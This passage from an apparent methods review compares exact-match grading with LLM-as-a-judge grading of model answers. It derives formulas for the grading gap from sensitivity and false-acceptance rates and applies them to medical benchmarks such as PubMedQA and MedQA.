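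A judge can also ignore the reference and grade from what it learned in training. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with wrong ones. They wrote two responses to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement, and told the judge to follow whichever reference it received. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of cases correctly with the original references and 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. Rejecting every response would have scored 50%, because half of them matched the supplied reference. Across the judges, performance fell most when the response matched the wrong reference.

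Real errors in a benchmark are usually more believable than random replacements, which are often absurd. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's score on SciQ fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, even with random replacements. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's problem but did not remove it, and step-by-step reasoning made it worse when the replacements were random. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer to the question.

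Grading from the judge model's own medical knowledge is useful when the reference answer is wrong. Warner and colleagues found that some newer judges have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they describe as both a benefit and an issue. The resulting score measures equivalence to the reference on some questions and correctness on others, and readers cannot tell from the verdicts alone which standard the judge applied to each question.

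A judge that does follow the reference repeats its errors. Feng and his co-authors collected 26 answers that an existing dataset had marked wrong but their annotators found true. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1 on average. Judges also given relevant facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. Telling judges to follow the reference more strictly would make this problem worse, so no single instruction can fix both this problem and judges' failure to follow the reference.

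The standard used to check a judge also affects whether it looks lenient or strict. In the main test by Feng and colleagues, annotators looked up the facts themselves. Measured against their judgments, a binary judge rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones, largely because the reference lists had gaps. That judge therefore looked strict, whereas Thakur and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 Turbo was lenient.

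An answer's style and authorship may also influence the verdict. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured long or well-formatted responses, responses that expressed no uncertainty, and text from their own model family. If the same holds in medicine, a suitably cautious answer could lose to a confident one. Bazoge guarded against family bias by choosing a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from outside the tested models' families. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* includes a small check on 37 patients, each with one diagnosis from an AI system and one from a person. The judge showed no sign of favouring either source, but there were too few disagreements to rule out a modest bias.

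Finally, a judge model can give different verdicts on the same answer. When Feng and his co-authors ran their binary judge twice on the same general-knowledge answers, about 1.8% of its verdicts changed. De Oliveira and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B pick the better response in each of about 3,000 biomedical pairs, including pairs from MedQA and PubMedQA, and ran it three times on each pair. Before training, the share of pairs it judged correctly at least once was 8 percentage points higher than the share it judged correctly every time. The model had no reference answer, so this figure may not apply to grading against one.

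The prompt matters more for weak judges than for strong ones. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best judges agreed with people about equally well under all four, while the others agreed less as the instructions grew longer. Most of the smaller judges also changed some verdicts when the researchers reordered the reference answers. This could affect the grading of BioASQ questions with many accepted synonyms.

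### Single judges, panels and two-stage grading

A single judge is the simplest design to run and describe. MedLoCoMo tried several judges, found their binary decisions completely consistent, and used Gemini 3 Flash Preview for all the results. That consistency is a good reason to use one judge on tightly constrained answers, but judges that agree could still all be making the same mistake.

Panels are meant to reduce the influence of any one model. The two judges that Warner and colleagues used on most open-ended tasks came from different companies. Two judges can tie, so the evaluator has to average their verdicts or set a rule for ties. Three can vote. If each of three judges is wrong on 10% of responses and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

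3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The errors of real judge models are correlated. The models grade against the same reference answer and were probably trained on much of the same text, so an outdated reference can make all three grade an answer wrongly.

An evaluator can also take a vote over repeated runs of one model, as de Oliveira and colleagues did. This reduces random variation but not consistent bias. Feng and co-authors show that averaging *R* independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by √*R* and leaves the systematic error unchanged. If a judge always gives credit for "calcium channels", running it again will not help, but a judge from another company might catch the mistake.

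In two-stage grading, the judge grades only the responses that fail exact match. This saves money and prevents the judge from rejecting a word-for-word match. Because the judge can only add acceptances, the two-stage score can never be lower than the exact-match score. A judge that grades every response can produce a lower score than exact match if it rejects enough exact matches.

The design works well when exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a pilot study of 141 general-knowledge answers, Feng and his co-authors found that exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. Biomedical quantities need more care, because a dose error that normalisation let through would never reach the judge. Containment would be an even riskier first stage, because it accepts negated mentions.

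FactForm, the grader developed by Feng and his co-authors, extends the idea. A judge model, rather than a string rule, decides whether the response matches a reference. If it does not, the grader consults a short note that a separate model call has written from Wikipedia passages. That call receives the question but not the response, so the response cannot influence the evidence. If the note does not settle whether the response is correct, the judge uses its own knowledge.

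The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them. Its balanced error, the average of its error on correct answers and its error on wrong ones, was 0.077, against 0.112 for the binary judge. FactForm did better because it rejected fewer correct answers, but it accepted more wrong ones (an error of 0.073 against 0.027) and cost about four times as much per answer. On answers that the original dataset had marked correct, where gaps in the references mattered less, the binary judge did better, with a balanced error of 0.192 against 0.244.

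## How the two error rates produce the gap

A grader can reject a correct response or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. These two rates and the tested model's true accuracy determine the score the grader gives. Exact match and judge models usually differ on both rates, so both differences can contribute to the gap between their scores.

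### Two formulas for the gap

The simplest way to calculate the grading gap is to count disagreements. Responses that both graders accept raise both scores equally, and responses that both reject raise neither, so only the others matter:

grading gap = 100 × (judge-only acceptances − EM-only acceptances) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of responses. An evaluator who has both sets of verdicts can calculate this gap without knowing which responses are truly correct.

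Two graders can disagree on many responses and still produce a small gap. If each grader accepts 50 responses that the other rejects, the gap is zero despite 100 disagreements. On *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real estate, the two scores differed by at most 0.31 points for each of four models, and the judge's score was lower for three of them. Yet the judge rejected some correct lists because the items were in a different order, which lowered its score, and accepted some lists as answers to "how many" questions, which raised it.

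The second formula starts from the error rates. Let θ be the model's true accuracy. A grader accepts some of the correct responses, which make up a share θ of the total, and some of the wrong ones, which make up the remaining 1 − θ:

observed accuracy = sensitivity × θ + false acceptance rate × (1 − θ)

Subtracting the exact-match version of this equation from the judge's version gives

grading gap = 100 × [(difference in sensitivity) × θ + (difference in false acceptance rate) × (1 − θ)]

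where each difference is the judge's rate minus exact match's rate. The first term is the net number of extra correct responses that the judge accepts, and the second is the net number of extra wrong ones, both in percentage points.

### An example with 1,000 responses

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 700 of its responses are truly correct. Exact match, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false acceptance rate of 0.01, accepts 525 correct responses and 3 wrong ones, giving a measured accuracy of 52.8%. The judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 0.10, accepts 665 correct responses and 30 wrong ones, giving a measured accuracy of 69.5%.

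The error rates do not determine how far the two sets of acceptances overlap. The table shows one plausible overlap.

| Accepted by | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders | 520 | 3 | 523 |
| Judge only | 145 | 27 | 172 |
| Exact match only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The first formula gives a gap of (172 − 5) / 1,000, or 16.7 points. The second gives the same figure by adding 14.0 points from the difference in sensitivity to 2.7 points from the difference in false acceptance. Of the 172 responses that only the judge accepts, 145 are correct answers that exact match missed and 27 are incorrect answers that the judge wrongly accepted, so both exact match's strictness and the judge's leniency contribute to the gap.

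The judge's score is half a percentage point below the true accuracy of 70%, but the judge graded 65 responses wrongly. It rejected 35 correct responses and accepted 30 wrong ones, and these errors almost cancel out in the total. A score close to the true accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

### Why the gap changes with the model's accuracy

The same two graders produce a different gap when the model's true accuracy changes. The next table varies that accuracy and keeps the graders' error rates fixed.

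| True accuracy | Exact match | Judge | Gap (points) | From sensitivity | From false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.2% | 35.5% | 12.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 52.8% | 69.5% | 16.7 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 67.6% | 86.5% | 18.9 | 18.0 | 0.9 |

The judge overstates the weakest model's accuracy by 5.5 points, and slightly more than half of the gap comes from wrong responses that the judge accepts. A weak model produces more wrong responses that the judge can mistakenly accept. The judge understates the strongest model's accuracy by 3.5 points because that model produces few wrong responses to accept and many correct ones to reject.

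Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true accuracy at which a judge's errors cancel:

break-even accuracy = false acceptance rate / (false acceptance rate + 1 − sensitivity)

On average, the judge overstates accuracy when a model's true accuracy is below the break-even point and understates it when true accuracy is above that point. For the judge in the example, the break-even point is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 66.7%. The same formula gives 3.8% for exact match, so exact match understates the accuracy of nearly any model worth testing. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can also use them to correct its score.

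Both graders make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. The models with true accuracies of 30% and 70% differ by 40 points, but the measured difference is 34.0 points with the judge and 29.6 with exact match. The shrinkage factor is the grader's sensitivity minus its false acceptance rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 0.85 for this judge and 0.74 for exact match.

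A judge model can have lower sensitivity than a rule-based grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders used in training, cites error rates for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

With those rates, a model whose true accuracy is 50% would score 44.8% by the rules and 58.7% by the judge. This 13.9-point gap would resemble the one in the invented example, but it would come entirely from the judge's false acceptances. At a true accuracy of 90%, the gap would be about −1.9 points. The size of a gap therefore cannot show which grader is closer to the truth. To find out, someone has to establish the correct verdicts for at least a sample of the responses.

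### Gaps on general-knowledge questions

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang et al., 2025) measured the gap on four reading-comprehension datasets, with about 1,000 questions from each. Eight open-weight models answered the questions, and three others judged the answers. The study left out yes/no questions because exact match scores them with little trouble, so its results are a better guide to questions that ask for a name or number than to questions with fixed labels.

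The judges' scores were between 15.9 and 81.9 points higher than the exact-match scores. The smallest gap was for Gemma 2 9B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The largest was for Mixtral 8x7B on HotpotQA, a similar dataset, where it scored 7.1% by exact match and 89.0% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Much of the variation came from the answering model. On HotpotQA, with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, the gap was 77.5 points for Mixtral and 32.3 for Gemma 2 9B.

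Ho and her co-authors used two-stage grading, which rules out a negative gap. In the invented example, the five responses that only exact match marked correct would no longer be subtracted, and the gap would rise from 16.7 to 17.2 points.

As a check, the team also had the judges grade every response, including the exact matches that had passed automatically. Most scores changed by less than a point, so the automatic passes do not explain the large gaps. However, Mixtral's score on one dataset rose by up to 3.6 points. Grading the exact matches cannot raise a score if the judge's verdicts on the other responses stay the same, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

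To check the judges' accuracy, two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand. They started with 200 questions and dropped 39 whose reference answers were wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. Averaged over the answering models, the correlation between the human verdicts and each grader's was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 with a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for the three judges, of which Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest.

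These figures support the view that exact match caused most of the gap, but the 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is. None of the labelled answers from Llama 3.1 70B was an exact match, even though the model scored 61.0% by exact match on one of the four datasets. A random sample would almost certainly have included some exact matches, so the labelled answers seem to come mainly from responses that exact match had rejected. Such a sample leaves out most of the answers that exact match correctly accepts.

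A correlation also does not distinguish false rejections from false acceptances. In the study, exact match wrongly rejected "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" because the reference was "2". The best judge accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", but the human grader did not. The judge's correlation with the human verdicts was 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations, where answers often listed more or fewer jobs than the reference. BioASQ's list questions could cause a similar problem.

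### When the gap nearly disappears

The two graders agree closely when answers are short and have few correct forms. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and used GPT-5 to judge only whether the final answer was equivalent to the reference. For 227 of the 339 main questions, the reference was an integer, so they could also grade those answers with fixed rules.

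The rule-based grades matched the judge's on 99.31% of the 70,431 responses that the rules could process. The judge alone accepted 351 responses and the rules alone accepted 132, so the first formula gives a gap of about 0.3 percentage points.

That figure covers only the responses from which the rules recovered an answer, which were 74.1% of the 95,072 responses to the integer questions. A strict exact-match score would count the other 24,641 as wrong. If the judge accepted half of those, the gap over all the responses would be about 13 points. The close agreement therefore shows that two integers are easy to compare once a program has extracted them, but failed extraction can still produce a large gap.

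Extraction also explains most of the remaining disagreements. When the response was a bare answer or put its final answer in a marked box, the two graders disagreed on 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements involved looser extraction rules, which took a number near an answer-like phrase or on the last line. Typically, the program extracted a number from the middle of the working, while the judge used the stated answer.

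Rule-based grading is less reliable when answers have more varied forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders on mathematics answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but average sensitivity was 86%. On general science questions, sensitivity fell below 60%. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts for this test, after the team checked it against human judgments on 1,000 examples.

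*General-Reasoner* (2025) found an even larger difference on questions from many fields. Its rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked correct, and missed them most often when the answer was a list or a piece of text. Some of the answers that Gemini accepted may have been wrong, so this figure is not a true measure of sensitivity. The pattern is still relevant to biomedicine, where many answers are names or lists of names.

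### When the graders rank models differently

If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, and it accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, its score rises with true accuracy. The grader may shrink the differences between models, but it will reverse their order only by chance. A systematic reversal happens when the error rates differ between models.

Exact match can rank a worse model above a better one if the better model answers in full sentences and the worse one gives bare names. Suppose the better model answers 70% of questions correctly and the worse one 60%. If exact match accepts 60% of the better model's correct answers, 90% of the worse model's, and 1% of wrong answers from either, it scores the better model at 42.3% and the worse one at 54.4%.

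Ho and her colleagues found a reversal of this kind on Quoref, a dataset that tests whether models can work out whom or what a passage refers to:

| Grader | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13.9% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5% | 82.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 88.4% |

Gemma led Mixtral by 44.7 points under exact match, but Mixtral led under two of the three judge models. Mixtral's lead under Qwen was only 0.7 points on 1,051 questions, which could easily be chance, and Gemma still led under Mistral. The two models were probably about equally accurate, and exact match probably created most of Gemma's lead. If all of Qwen's verdicts were correct, exact match accepted about 73% of Gemma's correct answers and only 17% of Mixtral's.

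String rules may reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based grader had lower sensitivity for models that reasoned at length than for weaker models, partly because only the stronger models could solve the problems with complicated answers. Such a grader would understate progress between model generations.

Judges can also reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges underestimated Gemma's accuracy and overestimated Qwen's. They were also very poor at telling Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (Youden's index was 0.09 for one judge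 and 0.18 for the other). This is an extreme case, but it shows that using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison.

Error rates also depend on the mix of responses. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), recent judges graded about 96% to 97% of all responses correctly, but only about 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones. With the basic prompt, 359 of their 406 errors were on ambiguous responses. A judge could therefore be less accurate on a model that often gives vague or partly correct answers than on one whose answers are clearly right or wrong.

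### The grading gap and the format effect

A grading gap is a difference between two verdicts on the same response, whereas a format effect involves different responses. When an evaluator removes the options from a multiple-choice question, the model can no longer guess from a short list, rule out unlikely options or recognise the right one.

Many studies remove the options and change the grader in the same step. Suppose the model in the 1,000-response example scores 82.0% when it sees the options, and that a program grades its letters without error. Its true accuracy without options is 70.0%, so the format effect is a drop of 12.0 points. The reported drop depends on the grader:

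| Format | Grader | Reported accuracy | Reported drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Option letter | 82.0% | |
| Options removed | Exact match | 52.8% | 29.2 |
| Options removed | Judge model | 69.5% | 12.5 |

A study that used exact match would report a format effect more than twice its true size. A study that used the judge would come close to the true size, but only because the judge's errors nearly cancel at this accuracy. If a weaker model's true accuracy fell from 50% to 30%, the drop measured with the same judge would be 14.5 points instead of 20. Results on FreeMedQA, a version of MedQA with the options removed, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

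String matching can have a sensitivity close to 1 for option letters and much lower for free text, so using it for both formats does not separate the grading gap from the format effect. An evaluator has to apply both graders to the same free-text responses to measure the grading gap. Measuring the format effect requires accurate verdicts in both formats, or at least good estimates of each grader's error rates in each format.

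In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how to test other explanations for a drop. They gave models 670 atmospheric science problems, first with four answer options and then without them. In the second format, the models had to write a program to calculate the answer. GPT-5.5's score fell 30.5 points, from 80.1% with options to 49.6% without.

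To test whether the numerical grading was too strict, the team accepted answers within 20% of the reference instead of 5%, which raised the score without options to 53.0%. They then corrected the multiple-choice score for lucky guesses, which lowered it to 73.5% and left a difference of 20.5 points. An evaluator who wants to measure the total effect of the format would leave out this correction, because lucky guesses are part of that effect. Across six models, the difference after both adjustments ranged from 20 to 39 points, and from 12 to 27 points once the team also removed problems with faulty reference answers.

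Even then, the second format required working code as well as the right calculation. The team found that this made little difference for models that could program well, but they treat the result for the weakest models as an upper limit on the format effect. Neither format used a judge model, so the study shows that removing the answer options can lower scores substantially even when scoring doesn't switch from string rules to a judge.

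Grading the same free-text responses with different judges also helps separate the two effects. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models 150 news questions with and without answer options, and three judge models graded the free-text answers. The estimated drop for each model varied by no more than 4% between judges, so the choice of judge had little influence on that result, although all three could share the same errors. The models' order was the same in both formats. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), by contrast, found that the order of leading models changed when they had to write their own answers.

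## PubMedQA and MedQA: fixed answers given in free text

PubMedQA and MedQA each store one fixed answer per question, but models often reply in sentences. If the model has seen the permitted answers, the grader only has to identify which one it chose, and a string rule and a judge model should usually agree. If an evaluator removes MedQA's options, the grader has to decide whether two medical phrases mean the same thing, and the scores from the two methods can differ by tens of points.

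### Turning prose into yes, no or maybe

Before exact-match grading, a program called a parser reduces each PubMedQA reply to "yes", "no" or "maybe". This is easy if the model replies with one word. In longer replies, searching for "no" is unreliable because medical writing often contains phrases such as "no significant difference".

The table shows five hypothetical replies to the earlier question about statins and atrial fibrillation, whose reference answer is "yes". The parser takes the first whole-word "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the judge receives the reference answer.

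| Reply | Parser | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, they do. | Reads "yes" and accepts | Should accept |
| Statins lowered the rate of atrial fibrillation. | Finds no label | Should accept |
| Statins lowered the rate, with no rise in complications. | Reads "no" and rejects | Should accept |
| Statins may help, but larger trials are needed. | Finds no label | Could go either way |
| Half as many statin patients developed it. Answer: no. | Reads "no" and rejects | Depends on the prompt |

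A stricter parser would accept a label only after a phrase such as "the answer is". It would no longer misread the reply about complications, but it would find no label there. A judge model can grade that reply because its meaning is clear.

Hedged replies are harder to score. "Statins may help, but larger trials are needed" could be a cautious "yes" or a "maybe". A judge given the reference might accept this reply whether the reference is "yes" or "maybe", so a model could gain credit for noncommittal replies. An evaluator can prevent this by hiding the reference, using the judge only to classify the reply as "yes", "no" or "maybe", and then comparing that label with the reference by exact match. The label then doesn't depend on the reference.

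The reply that ends in "Answer: no" contradicts its own evidence. A parser uses the stated answer, but a judge model might give credit for the evidence unless the prompt limits grading to the final answer.

Small shifts between "yes" and "maybe" can affect PubMedQA's macro-F1 more than its accuracy.

### How evaluators score PubMedQA

Most evaluators avoid these problems by making the model choose a label. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes exact-match results for 13 models. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's software, presents PubMedQA questions with three numbered options and measures accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 74.8% on the 500 test questions, with a standard error of 1.9 points. EvalScope, another evaluation package, requires the model to answer PubMedQA questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe" and no explanation. It also reports the shares of "yes" and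 "maybe" answers, which can help reveal a parser that assigns the same label to too many replies.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, including the PubMedQA test set. They extracted the label from each reply and compared it with the reference. The models scored between 74.8% and 81.6%.

No published study appears to have graded the same PubMedQA yes/no/maybe replies both by exact match and with a judge model, so any estimate of the gap between the two methods has to be indirect. Zhu and colleagues used a judge to rate free-form answers from 1 to 10, and *PubMed Reasoner* used one to rate the quality of the reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a judge on their other three benchmarks but not on PubMedQA, because hiding the words "yes", "no" and "maybe" does not make its questions open-ended.

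Parse-failure rates give a rough bound. Suppose a parser finds no label in a share *u* of the replies, the evaluator counts those replies as wrong, and the two graders agree on all the others. Then

grading gap = 100 × *u* × *a*

where *a* is the share of the unparsed replies that the judge accepts. Because *a* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed the parse-failure rate.

The available parser failure rates come from other tests. In *Calibrated?*, the study of bias in medical question answering, the parser missed at most 0.8% of the letters that one medical model wrote. In a hand check of 500 replies to simple mathematics questions in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the parser failed on 1.3%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which proposes an alternative to string rules, lists failure rates for MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The last column of the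 table assumes that 78% of the unparsed replies are correct, about what current models score on PubMedQA.

| Test and model | Parse-failure rate, and so the largest possible gap (points) | Gap if the judge accepts 78% of unparsed replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple choice, one medical model | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Basic mathematics, several models | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| MMLU, Apertus 70B | 2.6 | 2.0 |
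| MMLU, Llama 3 3B | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| MMLU, EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 73.4 |

The gap on PubMedQA is therefore probably about a point or less for a strong model that follows the instruction to give a label, but it could be very large for a small model that ignores the instruction.

A judge model could not resolve every failure. In the mathematics study, 47% of the failures were replies with several contradictory answers, 31% had an answer buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% were broken output, such as one character repeated endlessly. Only the replies with buried answers clearly contain something a judge could grade, and they made up about 0.4% of all replies.

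The bound also doesn't count labels the parser misreads. The mathematics parser extracted a wrong answer 0.9% of the time. A parser that searches prose for "no" could make more errors, so the estimate of about a point applies to replies that consist of a label or clearly mark one.

### Label noise in PubMedQA

The reference labels limit what readers can conclude from either score. In Jin and colleagues' original PubMedQA experiments, a single human annotator matched the agreed label on only 78.0% of questions. Model scores on PubMedQA have also barely risen, from the 81.2% that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite for GPT-4 in 2023 to 81.6% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, their best model of 2026. On MedQA, the best score rose from 86.5% to 94.7% over the same period.

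Doubtful labels may explain part of this plateau. The twelve models in the main comparison all missed the same 42 of the 500 PubMedQA questions (8.4%), against 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions (0.9%). Many of the disputed PubMedQA items depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One asks whether counting the small follicles in the ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone test. The reference answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". Another asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is adequate on its own for measuring how stroke patients fare. The reference answer is "yes", but all twelve answered "no".

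Agreement among models does not prove that the label is wrong, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 audit all 107 questions that every model missed across the four benchmarks. It flagged 65 answer keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. A second review upheld those flags, but no clinician checked them.

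If a judge relied on its own medical knowledge and overruled the label on all 42 questions, its score for each of the twelve models would be 8.4 points higher than exact match, even if every reply were a single word. Wording would not cause this difference, which would be larger than the 6.8 points between the best and worst of the 14 models.

Readers also need to know whether the model saw the abstract. *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on PubMedQA's questions with and without retrieved documents. GPT-4o scored 52.6% with no documents and 71.2% with 20 passages from a medical collection. Both figures measure accuracy on the same three labels, so the 18.6-point difference comes from the information the model had.

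### Reading the letter in MedQA

When MedQA questions keep their answer options, graders usually compare letters. AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* page reports exact match on 1,000 questions and lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the top to separate strong models well. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used all 1,273 test questions. Its dataset checks confirmed that each reference letter matched the text of the correct answer, which matters for graders that accept either form.

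MMLU has the same four-option format as MedQA, so its parse-failure rates are a reasonable first guide to MedQA's. But parsers fail more often on harder questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the failure rate for Gemma 3 27B was 0.1% on MMLU and 3.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Apertus 70B, it was 2.6% on MMLU and 21.2% on GPQA. MedQA's patient cases average 118 words and may also lead models to reason at length before they answer, so its failure rates could be higher than MMLU's.

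Even a small rate of parsing failures can change the order of the best models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, the top four models scored between 94.0% and 94.7% on MedQA. If a parser missed 1% of the leader's answer letters and none of the others', the leader could drop to fourth place.

A tolerant string rule like the one Warner and colleagues wrote reduces such failures. An evaluator could instead give a judge model the options and the reply and ask which option the reply gives. The evaluator can keep the reference answer hidden from the judge, as in the yes/no/maybe version. However, the judge may answer the medical question itself instead of reporting the choice in the reply.

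*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a judge in this way, but on answers from models that had not seen the options. The judge chose the same option as human annotators for 95.5% of 300 answers. Replies written with the options in view should be easier to classify. But when a parser already reads more than 99% of the letters, a judge can improve little, and using it to regrade every reply could introduce more errors than it removes. The judge would be most useful for the replies that the parser could not read.

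No study of multiple-choice MedQA appears to have reported both exact-match and judge scores for the same replies. Park and colleagues' results in mathematics suggest that the two scores would differ very little when the final answer is clearly marked.

### Exact match without the options

When a multiple-choice question is given without its options, the text of the correct option is the natural reference answer. A model that has not seen this text may word a correct answer differently. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the reference answer to a question asking for a tool used in gene editing is "CRISPR". The model answered "CRISPR-Cas9", which the judge accepted but exact match would reject.

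The researchers withheld the answer options on 2,576 questions. These were all of their MedQA questions plus two similar sets, MedMCQA and MedBullets. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedBullets was written for people preparing for the US exam. The 12 main models produced 30,912 free-text answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded them against the text of the correct option, without seeing its letter.

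On average, the judge accepted 50.9% of the answers. Only 3,892 of the 30,912 answers (12.6%) repeated the correct option word for word, and the judge accepted all of them. A strict string comparison would therefore have given a score of about 12.6%, which is 38.3 points below the judge's average. About three-quarters of the answers that the judge accepted were worded differently from the reference.

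Normalisation and alias lists would narrow this gap, but probably not close it. On average, the answers that the judge accepted contained 71.1% of the reference's words, with rare words counting for more, while rejected answers contained 20.8%. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, the accepted answer had the higher word overlap 83.5% of the time. It was also closer to the reference in 87.1% of pairs when similarity was measured with text embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers. Both measures track the judge's verdicts, but no cut-off on either would reproduce them.

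False acceptances by the judge are unlikely to have caused most of the 38-point gap. An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 25 acceptances and 25 rejections, agreed with 49 of the verdicts, and called one acceptance borderline. The expert could see the judge's reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared a judge model with a looser string-matching rule in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They needed an automatic grader to train a medical model by rewarding correct answers. They began with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA and removed those that were easy, short or likely to have more than one right answer. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions, producing a set of 40,000.

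GPT-4o also served as the judge. The string rule, which the paper calls exact match, was a form of containment that searched each response for the correct answer. The team checked 200 verdicts by hand for each of the two stages of training. GPT-4o was right on 96.5% in the first stage and 94.5% in the second, while the string rule was right on 70.5% and 74.5%. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 20,000 graded examples was right more than 90% of the time, so this task does not require a frontier model as the judge.

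Those percentages measure how often each grader was right, not how many answers it accepted, so the difference between them is not the grading gap, but they do limit how large the gap can be. In the first stage, the string rule misgraded 29.5% of the responses and the judge misgraded 3.5%. If all the string rule's mistakes were false rejections, its score was 29.5 points too low. The judge's score could be off by up to 3.5 points in either direction, which puts the gap between 26 and 33 points. The same calculation gives 20 to 31 points for the second stage. The true gap would be smaller if the string rule also accepted some wrong answers.

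Ngo and colleagues graded the same short answers by exact match and with a GPT judge, on material based on PubMedQA, MedQA, BioASQ and MMLU. GPT-4o wrote extra questions about documents related to each original question, with a short phrase from the document as the reference answer. Three models answered these questions. Exact-match accuracy was between 20% and 30%, and the average mark from the judge was above 80% in every setting.

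The judge's figure includes half marks for partly correct answers, so it is not an accuracy. But an average of 80% requires at least 60% of the answers to earn full marks, so the gap is at least 30 points even if only full marks count as correct. This gap applies to questions about a document's text, not to the benchmarks' own questions, so it is not evidence of a 30-point gap on PubMedQA's yes/no/maybe labels. Exact match did badly here even though the models could read the documents containing the answers. A model can choose a slightly different phrase and still be right, as with the "monsoon trough" in SQuAD.

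| Study | Answers and judge | String result | Judge result | Grading gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 30,912 answers from 12 models to MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets; Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.6% of answers repeat the correct option | 50.9% accepted | 38.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, first stage | 200 answers to rewritten MedQA and MedMCQA questions; GPT-4o | 70.5% of verdicts right (containment) | 96.5% of verdicts right | 26 to 33, if containment made only false rejections |
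| Chen and colleagues, second stage | 200 answers to rewritten MedQA and MedMCQA questions; GPT-4o | 74.5% of verdicts right (containment) | 94.5% of verdicts right | 20 to 31, on the same assumption |
| Ngo and colleagues | Answers from three models to generated questions based on four benchmarks; a GPT judge | 20% to 30% accepted | Average mark above 80% | At least 30, counting only full marks |

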